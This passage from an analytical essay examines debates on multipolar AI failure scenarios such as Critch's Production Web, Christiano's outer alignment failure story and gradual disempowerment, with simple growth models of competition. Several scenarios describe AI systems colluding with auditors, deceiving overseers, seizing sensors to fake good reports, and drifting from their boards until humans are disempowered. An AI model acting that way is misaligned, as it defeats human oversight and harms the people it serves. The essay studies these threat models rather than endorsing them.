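He does argue for taking the stories seriously, suggesting that if readers can easily imagine them, it is probably because the background market forces seem fairly realistic. This has some merit, since a reader who accepts both 1a and 1b can't be relying on the order in which jobs disappear. But a story can also be easy to imagine because it is vivid, or because it passes quickly over unlikely steps. A reader who finds all four versions plausible may only be accepting, or failing to notice, the assumptions the versions share.

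Version 1c is the most revealing because Critch lets things go well at first. The banks keep up and the regulators get their reports, but then countries begin to compete for business and the story returns to its original course. This could be a good example of robustness, in which a second source of pressure cancels a departure from the path, or Critch may have added the competition just to reach the ending he wanted. We can't tell which from the story alone, because the answer depends on how real governments behave when a profitable industry can move abroad. Critch mentions policy research which found that races to the top and to the middle have historical precedents, as well as races to the bottom, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries.

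A harder test would keep the same actors and change an assumption. For example, a new version, 1e, might have the three largest economies agree that a person must approve every contract above a certain size, and enforce the rule on imports. If the companies still escaped human control, it would be interesting to know how. None of the existing versions tries anything like this, although 1c comes close.

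### The premises that carry the weight

The stories depend mainly on three shared premises: companies adopt the most efficient option, regulators fall behind, and nobody negotiates a slowdown.

Adam Shimi, who mentored newcomers to alignment research, ranked Critch's post among the most important ever written on AI timelines and disaster scenarios, in a review that the forum LessWrong included in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023). He thought the post taught an easily missed lesson, that a catastrophe doesn't require one agent to take over the world. But he found some of its assumptions unconvincing. In reply to a reader, he said Critch assumes that a significant part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Shimi objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a company that replaces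 its staff. He expected that more work on the scenarios could fix most of these problems.

His doubts are most convincing when applied to the start of the story. Suppose a company has a human manager who takes a day to approve each deal. If it sells bread to households, the delay loses it very little business. If most of its customers are automated companies that want an answer within a minute, it loses nearly all of them. Keeping people in charge therefore loses a company more business as other companies automate, and a premise that is weak in the first year could be strong by the tenth. But the story still needs a reason for the economy to keep automating through the early years, when slow companies and loyal customers are still common.

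Efficiency also depends on what buyers want, and at first the buyers are human. Alexander raised this objection to his own scenario in *Ascended Economy?*. The first companies have to sell to people and later ones sell to those companies, so every company ultimately exists to meet some human demand. Humans should also remain the stockholders of last resort. Alexander could imagine a steel company and a mining-robot company that supplied only each other forever, but he thought such a loop would form only by accident, since nobody would want to pay for it. He allowed that small mismatches might add up if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from its final human customer. Critch's web becomes a closed loop far more easily, and Critch says little in his post about what the human shareholders do with their votes and dividends as this happens.

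Critch acknowledges that his story depends on regulators falling behind. He says it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks lose track of the companies, "only that they fall behind eventually". Critch and Russell give some reason to expect this. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. Critch and Russell say the same was true of the tobacco industry "for many years", which suggests that regulators can catch up. They also describe how the US Food and Drug Administration protects people from harms too gradual for any one consumer to notice, such as traces of lead in food. This example is encouraging, though a regulator of AI companies might have far less time.

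The failure to strike a bargain is easy to overlook in the 2021 stories. Boards worry and citizens complain, but Critch rarely says who tried to negotiate a slowdown or why the talks failed. He later told commenters that he should have written "bargaining failure" at more points. Critch and Russell correct this in a four-step analysis of their version:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
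2. Companies hand over control bit by bit, because automation makes them faster and because deals go through more quickly with other automated companies.
3. Humans can't agree on when and how much to slow down or stop.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no economic incentive to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

The argument depends heavily on the third step, because an enforceable agreement to slow down could also weaken the premises about efficiency and regulators. If no company may automate its contracts, none has to do so to keep up with rivals, and regulators would have time to understand what they were regulating. Critch and Russell partly explain the failure by saying that the change is too gradual to provoke collective action. That explanation fits badly with an economy that replaces its workforce in a few years, though it may hold for one that changes over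 decades.

Another forum member disagreed with Shimi about the post's lesson. This reader accepted that the post was well written and gave proofs of concept for problems unrelated to agency, but thought that most of the danger comes from agents and that the post was therefore a distraction. The stories can't settle this disagreement, because at most they show that a structural catastrophe is conceivable, and the two reviewers disagreed about how much of the danger is structural.

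### The same plot as a story of misalignment

A week after Critch's post, Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier. He said it was similar to Critch's post in many ways. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective developers train a system on matches what they want from it.

The story's opening could have come from the Production Web. AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, then design new factories that mostly make components for other automated factories. People are frightened, but no country can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Humans no longer understand what the machines are doing and can judge them only by their results.

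Judging AI systems by results goes wrong in small ways at first. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city still look good. People respond sensibly by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising any deception discovered later. The machines learn to avoid anything that will ever look bad. Eventually they disable the sensors, or seize them and make them show that all is well, and humans end up dead or powerless.

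Christiano insisted that every machine in his story is misaligned. Each one searches for plans that humans will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they achieve this. He denied that any of them were trying to help but failed because of how they interacted. Aligned watchdogs, he said, would have explained the danger to people. In his account, people keep using machines they don't understand because of competition, and this ends in disaster because of the machines' goals.

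In Critch's account, competition plays both roles, or nearly so. The two plots are so similar that an observer inside either story, watching factories multiply and audits become meaningless, might not be able to tell which one it was. The observer would need to know what the machines were trying to do, and whether machines that were trying to help would have been driven to the same result.

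## Would well-aligned AI systems prevent the outcome?

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the failures in Critch's stories happen because the AI systems are misaligned in the usual sense, since the management assistants and DAOs don't pursue the goals of their own users and owners. If that is right, solving single-single alignment would have prevented the disaster, and competition explains only why people put misaligned systems in charge.

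Kosoy did see ways a multipolar world could need extra research. Loyal systems working for different people might leave everyone worse off, as the boats do on the overfished lake. A loyal system might also have to compete with disloyal ones already in use. But Kosoy couldn't find these problems in the stories as Critch told them. Critch replied that he meant the clash between loyal systems, and he asked Kosoy to point to a single decision in the stories that showed a system betraying its owner.

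Paul Christiano admitted that the stories describe few concrete decisions, so he asked how a loyal company would behave at each stage. It would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. We can predict this behaviour from competition, but not what happens to the proceeds, and Christiano saw no reason why a loyal company would stop passing them to its shareholders. A loyal chief executive who saw disaster coming would discuss it with the board. If food and oxygen ran short, loyal machines would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories.

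Christiano saw two possibilities. If the automated chief executives are disloyal by the end, perhaps because loyal ones handed control to disloyal successors, Kosoy is right. If they are loyal but can't help people without losing to rivals, Critch needs to explain what a company gives up by staying responsive to its owners.

Critch's wording supports the critics. In the post, people eventually realise that the companies have been pursuing "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". In the comments, Critch said he would have called the companies imperfectly aligned, but was happy to use Christiano's word, "misaligned".

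Another commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even today, arguing that they try to raise their share price, which can hurt shareholders. If a company increases its profits by poisoning the river beside a shareholder's house, the shareholder makes money but also gets sick. Someone who owns shares in two rival companies loses money when one destroys the other. An AI system that served a company's official purpose perfectly might therefore harm all of its owners. Whether that system counts as aligned depends on whether it is meant to serve the company or its owners, which became a central issue when the argument resumed in 2025.

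### Boards that stop checking in

Critch's main reply was an account of how loyalty could slip by degrees. At first an automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the directors correct it when its plans depart from what they want. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the board tells the machine to decide more on its own. The machine may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, and they fail to strike a bargain. (Critch mentions antitrust law as an obstacle.)

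The machine in this account never disobeys the company's directors. It keeps them content with its decisions, given what their competitors are doing, but the company moves away from their values because they told the machine to hurry. Critch adds that companies find it easier to make deals over a simple objective, such as producing more, than over a complicated one, such as protecting human values.

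Christiano disagreed that such a machine is nearly aligned. He saw keeping people happy for the moment while drifting further from what they really want as a central case of misalignment. He would also expect this outcome if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies used existing methods anyway. In his view, a machine is clearly misaligned if it does good things only when somebody can check, and it understands that its other actions will lead to its owner's death.

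An AI chief executive that no longer meets its board will sometimes guess wrong about what the directors want, and may close a factory in a town that one of them cares about. As in Christiano's example of the apples and oranges, a machine that makes this mistake out of ignorance can still be trying to do what the board wants. Critch can therefore describe the early drift without any misalignment in Christiano's sense. He can't describe the ending that way, because a machine would know that its directors want to breathe even if it never met them. If it keeps using up the oxygen, either it doesn't care or it can't prevent the loss.

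A loyal machine that can't prevent the loss is in the same position as a boat owner on the lake. Suppose a thousand companies each do a thousandth of the damage to a region's drinking water. A loyal machine running one of them could close its plants, but that would ruin the shareholders and prevent only 0.1% of the damage. It would do better to explain the problem to the board and press for a limit that binds all thousand companies. This version of the argument is close to what Critch said he meant. It doesn't assume that any machine is disloyal, but it has to include a reason why nobody manages to impose the limit.

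One participant in the thread suspected that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-in in mind. An AI system that a small team can correct in a couple of days was only slightly misaligned, but one that takes a large share of the human effort that went into training it was seriously misaligned. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as AI becomes more capable, whereas Critch may expect them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

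The two expectations call for different remedies. If checking is easy but costs a company business, governments could require every company to do it, so no company would lose business by being careful. If checking is hard, the same rule might produce only reassuring reports, as the audits eventually do in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

### What very small errors add up to

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He thinks of it as a quantity that research can raise but is unlikely to make perfect, and he considers it unsafe to treat numbers very close to 1 as if they were exactly 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but

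$$0.9999^{10^6} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

He didn't specify what the million things are. They could be decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being acceptable. A million decisions would then include 100 bad ones on average, and the tiny number is the chance that none are bad. It is humanity's chance of survival only if the errors are independent and each one is fatal.

Neither assumption is safe. If each bad decision has a probability $q$ of doing irreversible harm, the chance of escaping such harm is roughly $e^{-100q}$. When $q$ is 1, this gives Critch's number. When $q$ is one in a thousand, it gives about 90%. The errors may not be independent either, since many companies could run copies of the same software. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw would spoil all million decisions or none of them, and the chance of no errors would be 99.99%. (The remaining 0.01% would be a very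 bad day.)

The number could also describe drift, if each AI system designs its successor and passes on 99.99% of its own alignment. About 37% remains after 10,000 generations and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that every error pushes in the same direction and that nobody corrects any. If each step adds an error of 0.0001 and check-ins remove 1% of the accumulated error, the total levels off at about 0.01, however many steps follow. If hurried boards let the check-ins remove only 0.01% each time, the total climbs towards 1, which means almost nothing of the original aim survives.

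The calculation therefore proves little by itself, but it is more worrying alongside the story about the boards, which gives a reason correction might weaken. Critch considered the opposite possibility, that systems close enough to perfect alignment would move closer still. He doubted that many systems would be close enough, or that anyone could say how close is enough without considering the other parties a system must bargain with.

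Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he held that the story is risky precisely to the extent that its machines are misaligned. In his view, the machines know of actions that would be much better for their owners but don't care.

### Honest advisers and the governments that could act

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, argued that honest AI advisers would lead governments to intervene. He noted that a few powers held much of the world's economy. In 2021 he put the US economy at more than \$20 trillion, or more than \$40 trillion with NATO allies and Japan, and China's at more than \$14 trillion, in a world economy of more than \$130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He argued that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders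 had AI advisers that wouldn't lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would learn that uncontrolled AI was going to kill them along with everybody else.

Shulman thought that a bargain was feasible among so few governments, and that they could make a large sacrifice and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to behave as they have in avoiding nuclear war, not as they have over climate change. He therefore thought that reasonably good single-single alignment would remove most of the risk. Competition still matters in his account because it is the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. His argument would also be weaker if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers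 before the superpowers could stop them.

Giving each of the ten boat owners an honest adviser wouldn't change what any of them earns by going out tomorrow, and the owners probably already know that they need a quota. So Shulman's argument relies heavily on there being only a few governments, with the power to enforce a rule on everyone else. Honesty matters more in the Production Web, where people are unsure for a long time whether the companies are serving them, and an honest AI system could tell them.

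A commenter on a later forum post, *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, also expected every major party to have superhuman advice, and argued that even a system built only to follow orders ought to speak up if it can foresee that an order will lead to disaster. The commenter was discussing cases where the danger of a winner-take-all contest is reasonably obvious to a superintelligent adviser. But a gradual drift may never involve an order that looks disastrous by itself.

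Critch answered Shulman with an example of this kind of drift. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, and both have powerful AI. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business. The change is too slight to prompt the leaders of A and B to regulate it together, but it makes A more productive. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop. The AI systems are loyal to the members of these subcultures, but the members don't care enough about preserving humanity. Critch put the chance of some such race ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

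Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch answered that groups with the same simple values cooperate more easily, an idea he credited to Wei Dai. So the parts of A and B that care about production would cooperate better than A and B do as a whole.

Christiano tested this on two widget industries. An American firm that shared its methods freely with Chinese firms would do worse than one that charged for them, and charging would also be better for the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. But two companies loyal to their shareholders could make the same agreement. Christiano seems right that Critch needed an example of cooperation that is possible for production-minded firms but not for loyal ones.

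### Loyal systems that bargain badly

Another commenter described to Shulman a version of Flash War in which nobody is disloyal. Leaders hand over most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe that the systems are very good at making them. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. Something triggers the commitments, and the war then moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that the machines are still better placed to fight it. The systems remain unsure how far the other side will go and fight on until nobody is left or civilisation can't recover.

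Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. He thought that systems powerful enough to be given control of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk and report it. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and wrongly assume they were good at this too, especially if a rival was hurrying to deploy its own. Military bureaucracies have been overconfident before. If leaders did judge the systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already done a lot of work on how AI systems cooperate.

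These systems make the same kind of honest mistake as the assistant who buys the wrong fruit, but on a far larger scale. The story shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is, which depends on whether AI systems will negotiate poorly at a time when they excel at most other things.

Kosoy suggested that people with loyal but uncooperative AI systems could ask them to design cooperative ones. The systems would also have reason to change themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy found it plausible, but not certain, that the problem of cooperation could be reduced to single-single alignment in this way. Shulman likewise expected intelligent, aligned systems to do the technical work on cooperation. But he thought the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between humans who are still developing the technology and don't yet have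 superintelligent systems to negotiate for them.

### Two failures, either of which might be enough to remove

Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, thought that Critch's story and Christiano's both become more plausible because humanity fails to coordinate and the machines aren't intent aligned. If people eliminated either failure, or made it significantly less bad, he thought neither story would be very plausible, and Critch agreed with him.

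This agreement is hard to reconcile with Critch's statement in the post that better preferences and weaker competition are both arguably necessary. If removing one failure is enough, a complete remedy for it makes the other remedy unnecessary. The two statements are compatible if we expect both remedies to be partial. For example, if a catastrophe requires both failures and each has an independent 40% chance of happening, the risk is 16%. Halving either chance reduces the risk to 8%, and halving both reduces it to 4%.

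On Shah's reading, a RAAP can at most explain why the result would be the same whichever imperfectly aligned systems filled the roles. Misalignment isn't a complete explanation either, since people who coordinated well could have refused to deploy those systems.

The disagreement affected research priorities. Critch wanted more researchers to study cooperation among many parties, and he expected technology companies to work hard on alignment anyway because they want their products to follow instructions. Christiano thought companies might settle for systems that please the board and pass every audit people can understand. He also found it odd that Critch's fictional companies adopt unreliable machines if the market rewards reliability. Critch answered that a system only has to be reliable enough to give its owner an advantage over rivals, which may be far less reliable than it must be to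 keep humanity safe.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) resumed the argument, claiming that humanity could permanently lose control without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. David Krueger, Critch's co-author in 2020, also co-wrote this paper.

The argument starts with the reasons economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't keep working if they neglect people completely. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People can buy coffee because others find it worthwhile to grow, ship and serve it, and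 because they have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work themselves.

If AI replaces that work, that dependence ends, and people's votes and purchases also have less influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Even murderous governments of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic needs, but a government run by machines might not. Problems also spread between systems, as when companies use their growing wealth to influence the politicians who might have restrained them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

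Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. They go beyond Critch's post by explaining why institutions might stop serving people even if no machine rebels. Christiano had asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in a company shared it. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a company serves people partly because it needs workers and customers, and that AI would remove that need. But shareholders can vote at a company's meetings without working for it, so this answer leaves much of Christiano's question open.

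### Who would ask the machines for advice?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in an online discussion of the paper that the problem would not be existential if single-single alignment were solved. People would ask their AI systems where different ways of governing would lead, and they would reject any that would leave all humans powerless. He expected people to keep explicit control of organisations, with AI representatives looking after their interests. He argued that directors and officials want to keep their power, so they would know better than to hand a company or ministry to an AI system that served the organisation's official mission instead of them. If a few organisations did get out of control, he thought the rest of the world could deal with them through the courts. He worried more about small groups of people using AI to seize power.

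Jan Kulveit answered that Greenblatt overestimated how much individuals control even today. He described chief executives and prime ministers as serving the institutions they nominally lead, in return for money and status. They mostly don't notice this exchange, and they sincerely believe they are doing what is best. Companies and states develop and deploy most AI, so AI systems are likely to be aligned with those institutions, which serve people much less well than they seem to. As far as he could tell, nobody was seriously trying to align an AI system with an individual human.

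He also asked who exactly would be seeking this advice, and imagined a wise and harmless AI system telling a worried citizen that humanity is indeed gradually losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. The system can't explain how to destabilise a government, because that would be illegal and the government's overseers are watching, so it offers some advice on mental health instead.

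Kulveit's joke exposes a weakness in the argument about advisers, because an AI can be honest and still refuse to help with the only thing that matters. The joke has less force against Greenblatt's strongest case, in which the person asking is a president or the owner of an AI company and the overseers work for that person. If Kulveit is right that leaders serve their institutions without noticing, an adviser might change their behaviour by pointing this out, if they wanted to hear it.

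Another participant who defended the paper proposed a contest. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in control.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive. He also changed the instruction so that B's AI would seek power in the same way as A's but defer to its humans on how to use the resources in the long run. If alignment were solved, B would then lose almost nothing by keeping its humans in charge.

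If alignment weren't solved, he expected B to pay a cost once. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B pauses for a month to work on safety. It still finishes first if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month gives it an even chance of solving alignment, it wins safely with probability

$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6},$$

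compared with 1/2 if it had not needed to pause. That is a severe loss, but Greenblatt attributed it to misaligned machines and to people in A who didn't care about keeping control. He thought the real disagreement was whether alignment costs something once or forever. The paper's defender expected companies to keep facing choices between safety and performance, because it would remain expensive to prove that even a perfectly aligned system was safe, and firms that skipped the proof would move faster.

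### All humans, or nearly all of them

Tom Davidson made a related objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He found that the most convincing versions of the threat either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. Wages may disappear, but he argues that people will still own capital. All income would then go to these human owners unless machines earned wages, which governments could tax heavily. A small fraction of people would end up with most of the wealth, but humanity would not have lost it.

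Davidson applied the same reasoning to politics, where a few dozen people might control the leading states and AI companies. He couldn't see why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost power if aligned, truthful AI assistants could warn them and help them coordinate. He accepted that every human could still be disempowered even if technical alignment succeeded, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

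Davidson also does not regard handing decisions to AI as necessarily bad. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might run things closer to how they want than they could themselves. This matters for judging the Production Web, because machines could come to make nearly all decisions long before humans lose effective influence, or without humans ever losing it.

Davidson then tried to build the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. Misaligned AI systems that don't seek power offer big commercial advantages. People come to think it is fine for these systems to spend resources on their own projects, and they increasingly prefer systems that play down the long-term danger. Sensible investors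 keep some control for a while, but they are a shrinking minority.

The scenario depends partly on its AI systems being moderately misaligned. Davidson doubted that this would last, since millions of fast AI systems would be researching alignment for years. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one from power-seeking AI. He allowed for a third possibility, in which the systems neither help much nor conspire, and people could make them truthful but don't.

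### What remains when "aligned" has one meaning

Some of this disagreement is only about what "aligned" means. People could describe the automated chief executive that obeys an order to skip its check-ins as either aligned or misaligned, depending on how they use the word.

| | What "aligned" means | The chief executive that skips check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The system is trying to do what its principal wants | Aligned if its mistakes come from ignorance, misaligned if it knowingly harms the board |
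| Critch | A matter of degree | Highly aligned at first, then less so as check-ins disappear |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The degree to which an AI system or a societal system satisfies what humans want | Depends on how well the results satisfy people, whoever gave the order |

The more broadly we define misalignment, the easier it is to blame it for a bad outcome. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, by Sam Clarke and a colleague, introduces a study of seven scenarios, including the Production Web. It defines an AI takeover as a future where AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that aren't desirable by human standards. If the Production Web counts as a takeover in this sense, its AI systems have undesirable goals by definition, and we can't infer from that classification whether better goals would have prevented the outcome.

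If everyone adopts Christiano's meaning of "aligned" and the machines are also honest and competent, the Production Web as Critch wrote it becomes hard to believe, because somebody would tell the boards what was happening and the machines would stop when asked. A version in which each company does a little damage to a shared resource could still happen if the companies and governments couldn't agree on a limit. Shulman's few governments could probably agree on one, but thousands of companies in countries that compete for their business might not, as in version 1c.

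People would also still disagree about whom AI systems should obey. Imagine one country where a ministry has an AI system loyal to the minister, and another where every citizen has a loyal system of their own. The systems in both countries satisfy Christiano's definition, but a citizen of the first may have no system to represent their interests when the ministry stops needing their taxes. Greenblatt and Davidson don't deny this. They claim that some humans would remain in control, and both treat extreme concentration of power as a serious danger.

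If they are right, single-single alignment could prevent human extinction, but nearly everyone could still lose effective influence over what happens to them, even if no AI system disobeyed its principal. Whether competition would then remove the few who still had influence depends on how much a company or a state loses by continuing to serve them.

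## How fast does competition remove agents that serve humans?

An agent that spends part of its resources on people has less to invest, so it will probably grow more slowly than a rival that spends nothing on them. Critch and Christiano agreed on this but disagreed about how much more slowly. Christiano thought the difference would be too small to matter before the end of time, unless single-single alignment turned out to be hard.

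### A smaller slice of a larger economy

Suppose an agent holds a share $x$ of all resources. Its own resources grow at the rate $g$, and the whole economy grows at the average rate $\bar{g}$. The agent's share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(g - \bar{g}).$$

An agent that grows by 3% a year in an economy that grows by 5% gets richer every year but loses about 2% of its share. If the ratio between the growth rates stays the same while the economy grows by a factor $F$, the fraction of its original share that the agent keeps is

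$$F^{\,g/\bar{g}\,-\,1}.$$

Time doesn't appear in this formula. An economy that grows by 3% a year needs about 310 years to become 10,000 times larger, and one that doubles every year needs just over 13. The slower-growing agent loses the same fraction of its share in both cases, so an AI boom would make the loss happen sooner but wouldn't change its size.

Christiano gave an example in the comments under Critch's post. The average saving rate is 99%, his own is 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He said that his share of the world would fall by about half. If everybody earns the same return and saves out of income, growth is proportional to saving, and he keeps rather more than that:

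$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69.$$

Alternatively, the loss might recur at each doubling of the economy, with Christiano keeping 95% of everything he owns while others keep 99%. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, so he keeps

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{13.3} \approx 0.58.$$

The answers differ because spending 5% of all wealth at each doubling reduces existing capital, while spending out of income does not. When an average saver's 100 units become 200, Christiano's 100 become about 194 if he spends out of income and 192 if he spends out of wealth. We get his "about half" if we ignore the 1% that other people spend, since $0.95^{13.3} \approx 0.51$, and this may be how he arrived at it. His point holds under any of these calculations, because a person who keeps half of their share of an economy that has grown 10,000-fold is still 5,000 times richer.

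The result is much more sensitive to the saving rate. This table keeps the average at 99% and varies the agent's own rate.

| Agent's saving rate | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth, spending out of income | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth, spending out of wealth at each doubling | Growth that halves the share, spending out of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | 87% | About $6 \times 10^{29}$-fold |
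| 95% | 69% | 58% | 28 million-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | About 2,000-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 2.5% | 17-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 4-fold |

Over this much growth, an agent that saves 90% still has a substantial share, but one that saves 75% has lost most of it. The formula also applies to other things that slow growth, such as a human manager who takes a day to approve each deal. A company that grows half as fast as the average keeps 1% of its share. We therefore need to know whether serving humans slows a company's growth by 4% or by 50%, but neither Critch nor Christiano had measurements.

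A constant saving rate probably exaggerates the cost of looking after people, who don't need to eat 10,000 times as much because the economy has grown. Suppose their needs cost a fixed amount $C$ each year, and their starting wealth $w_0$ earns a return $R$. Compared with a rival that started with the same wealth and saves everything, they end up with a fraction approaching

$$1 - \frac{C}{R\,w_0}.$$

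If meeting humans' needs takes 5% of an agent's first-year income, the agent never falls more than 5% behind its competitors, however long the competition lasts. Christiano similarly said that a culture could use a small fraction of its initial endowment to give every living human a rapidly rising quality of life.

But if their needs cost more than their first year's income, the expression is negative, and they spend their wealth until none is left. People who live on wages and own no capital are in this position as soon as their wages stop. The calculation also fails if automated companies bid up the price of land and energy, because $C$ then rises with the economy.

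Governments could easily outweigh effects of this size. Christiano noted that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than his example requires. He guessed that Critch might expect low-tax countries to win in the end, but thought this would take even longer, and that war typically takes wealth from people much faster. He was more concerned about a war between blocs with different saving rates, or a race into space with insecure property rights. Critch shared the concern about war.

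### Postponing the benefits

Christiano also referred Critch to an older argument about competition, in Shulman (2012), *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. Shulman imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

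Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost as fast as the Locusts, because they can postpone the happy lives until their probes have reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Until then, their probes only need to carry some extra instructions. A probe must already carry an AI system, astronomical data and a vast store of technical knowledge, so the instructions might increase its data by one part in a billion. Data is also a small part of a probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it down by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than random differences in the distances between stars.

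Even a handicap this small would be decisive if competition went on forever. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so selection has limited time to work. Shulman also expects the instructions to survive copying, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors far better than living cells can.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments, provided the Eudaimonians were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter pointed out that the settlers would also need to be able to defend what they had claimed.

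The Eudaimonians save practically everything and spend it at the end. People on Earth can't do this, since they have to eat and breathe during the competition. Shulman's argument also assumes machines that reliably carry out their makers' wishes. It therefore answers the worry that caring about people is inherently a losing strategy, but it doesn't show whether people would get through the first few decades in control of such machines.

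### Why Critch expected a faster loss

Critch agreed that supporting humans is only a small handicap in the long run. But he thought that in the early stages of a multipolar transition to advanced AI, agents that pursue power and ignore human values would quickly outcompete the rest. In his example of two cultures, the small advantages of the business-minded subculture add up. The handicap could well be larger early on because companies still involve people in decisions, and an automated company that stops to consult its board loses time as well as money.

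Critch next argued that the easiest way for people in the careful culture to gain influence may be to copy the ruthless subculture or invest in it. Imitation can reduce the number of careful companies much faster than differences in growth can. If 10% of the remaining careful companies became ruthless each year, half would have switched in less than seven years, even if both kinds of company grew at the same rate.

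Christiano still wanted to know why the ruthless subculture had first got ahead, but he accepted that it would have an advantage once people were copying it. What they copy also matters. A company can adopt a rival's software without adopting the rival's indifference to its shareholders. Copying a method spreads indifference only if the two come together, as they might if the method is to stop asking people what they want.

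Critch's third argument was Wei Dai's idea that shared values make cooperation easier. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Many industries favour large companies because of fixed costs or network effects. But the cost of coordinating human employees rises faster than their number, which eventually limits a company's size, as Rohin Shah noted in a summary under the post. AGIs might avoid much of that cost by merging their utility functions, the formulas that describe their goals. Alternatively, copies of a single AGI, all loyal to one person, could run a much larger part of the economy than any company does now.

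Dai's argument implies that agents who want the same thing have an advantage, whatever that thing is. A million copies loyal to somebody who loves children are as united as a million copies that want to maximise production. Large groups of people who want different things are at a disadvantage, so the argument supports a fear of concentrated power better than it supports Critch's prediction that the winners will care about nothing except growth.

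Christiano objected that the companies in the Production Web, like the firms in his widget example, don't have shared values in the necessary sense. If a laboratory and a manufacturer both care only about total production, the laboratory will give its results away. But Critch's companies compete for their own profit and influence, so they would have to solve the same bargaining problem as anyone else even to share the cost of infrastructure.

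Suppose, using invented figures, that companies that share their research grow by 6% a year and companies that don't share grow by 5%. A company that uses the shared research but keeps its own results secret might grow by 7%. The sharing group then outgrows other groups, but the secretive companies outgrow the rest of the sharing group. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates these two effects. The sharing won't last unless something excludes the secretive companies.

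Critch replied that the alliance might form between parts of companies. The departments that are quickest and simplest to deal with would make the most bargains with one another and gradually take over their companies. Each step would look good for the company, taking its rivals' behaviour as given. This is a possible account of politics within companies, but it still doesn't explain why a department would give up profit to benefit its counterpart at a rival firm.

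### When selection favours AI that helps people

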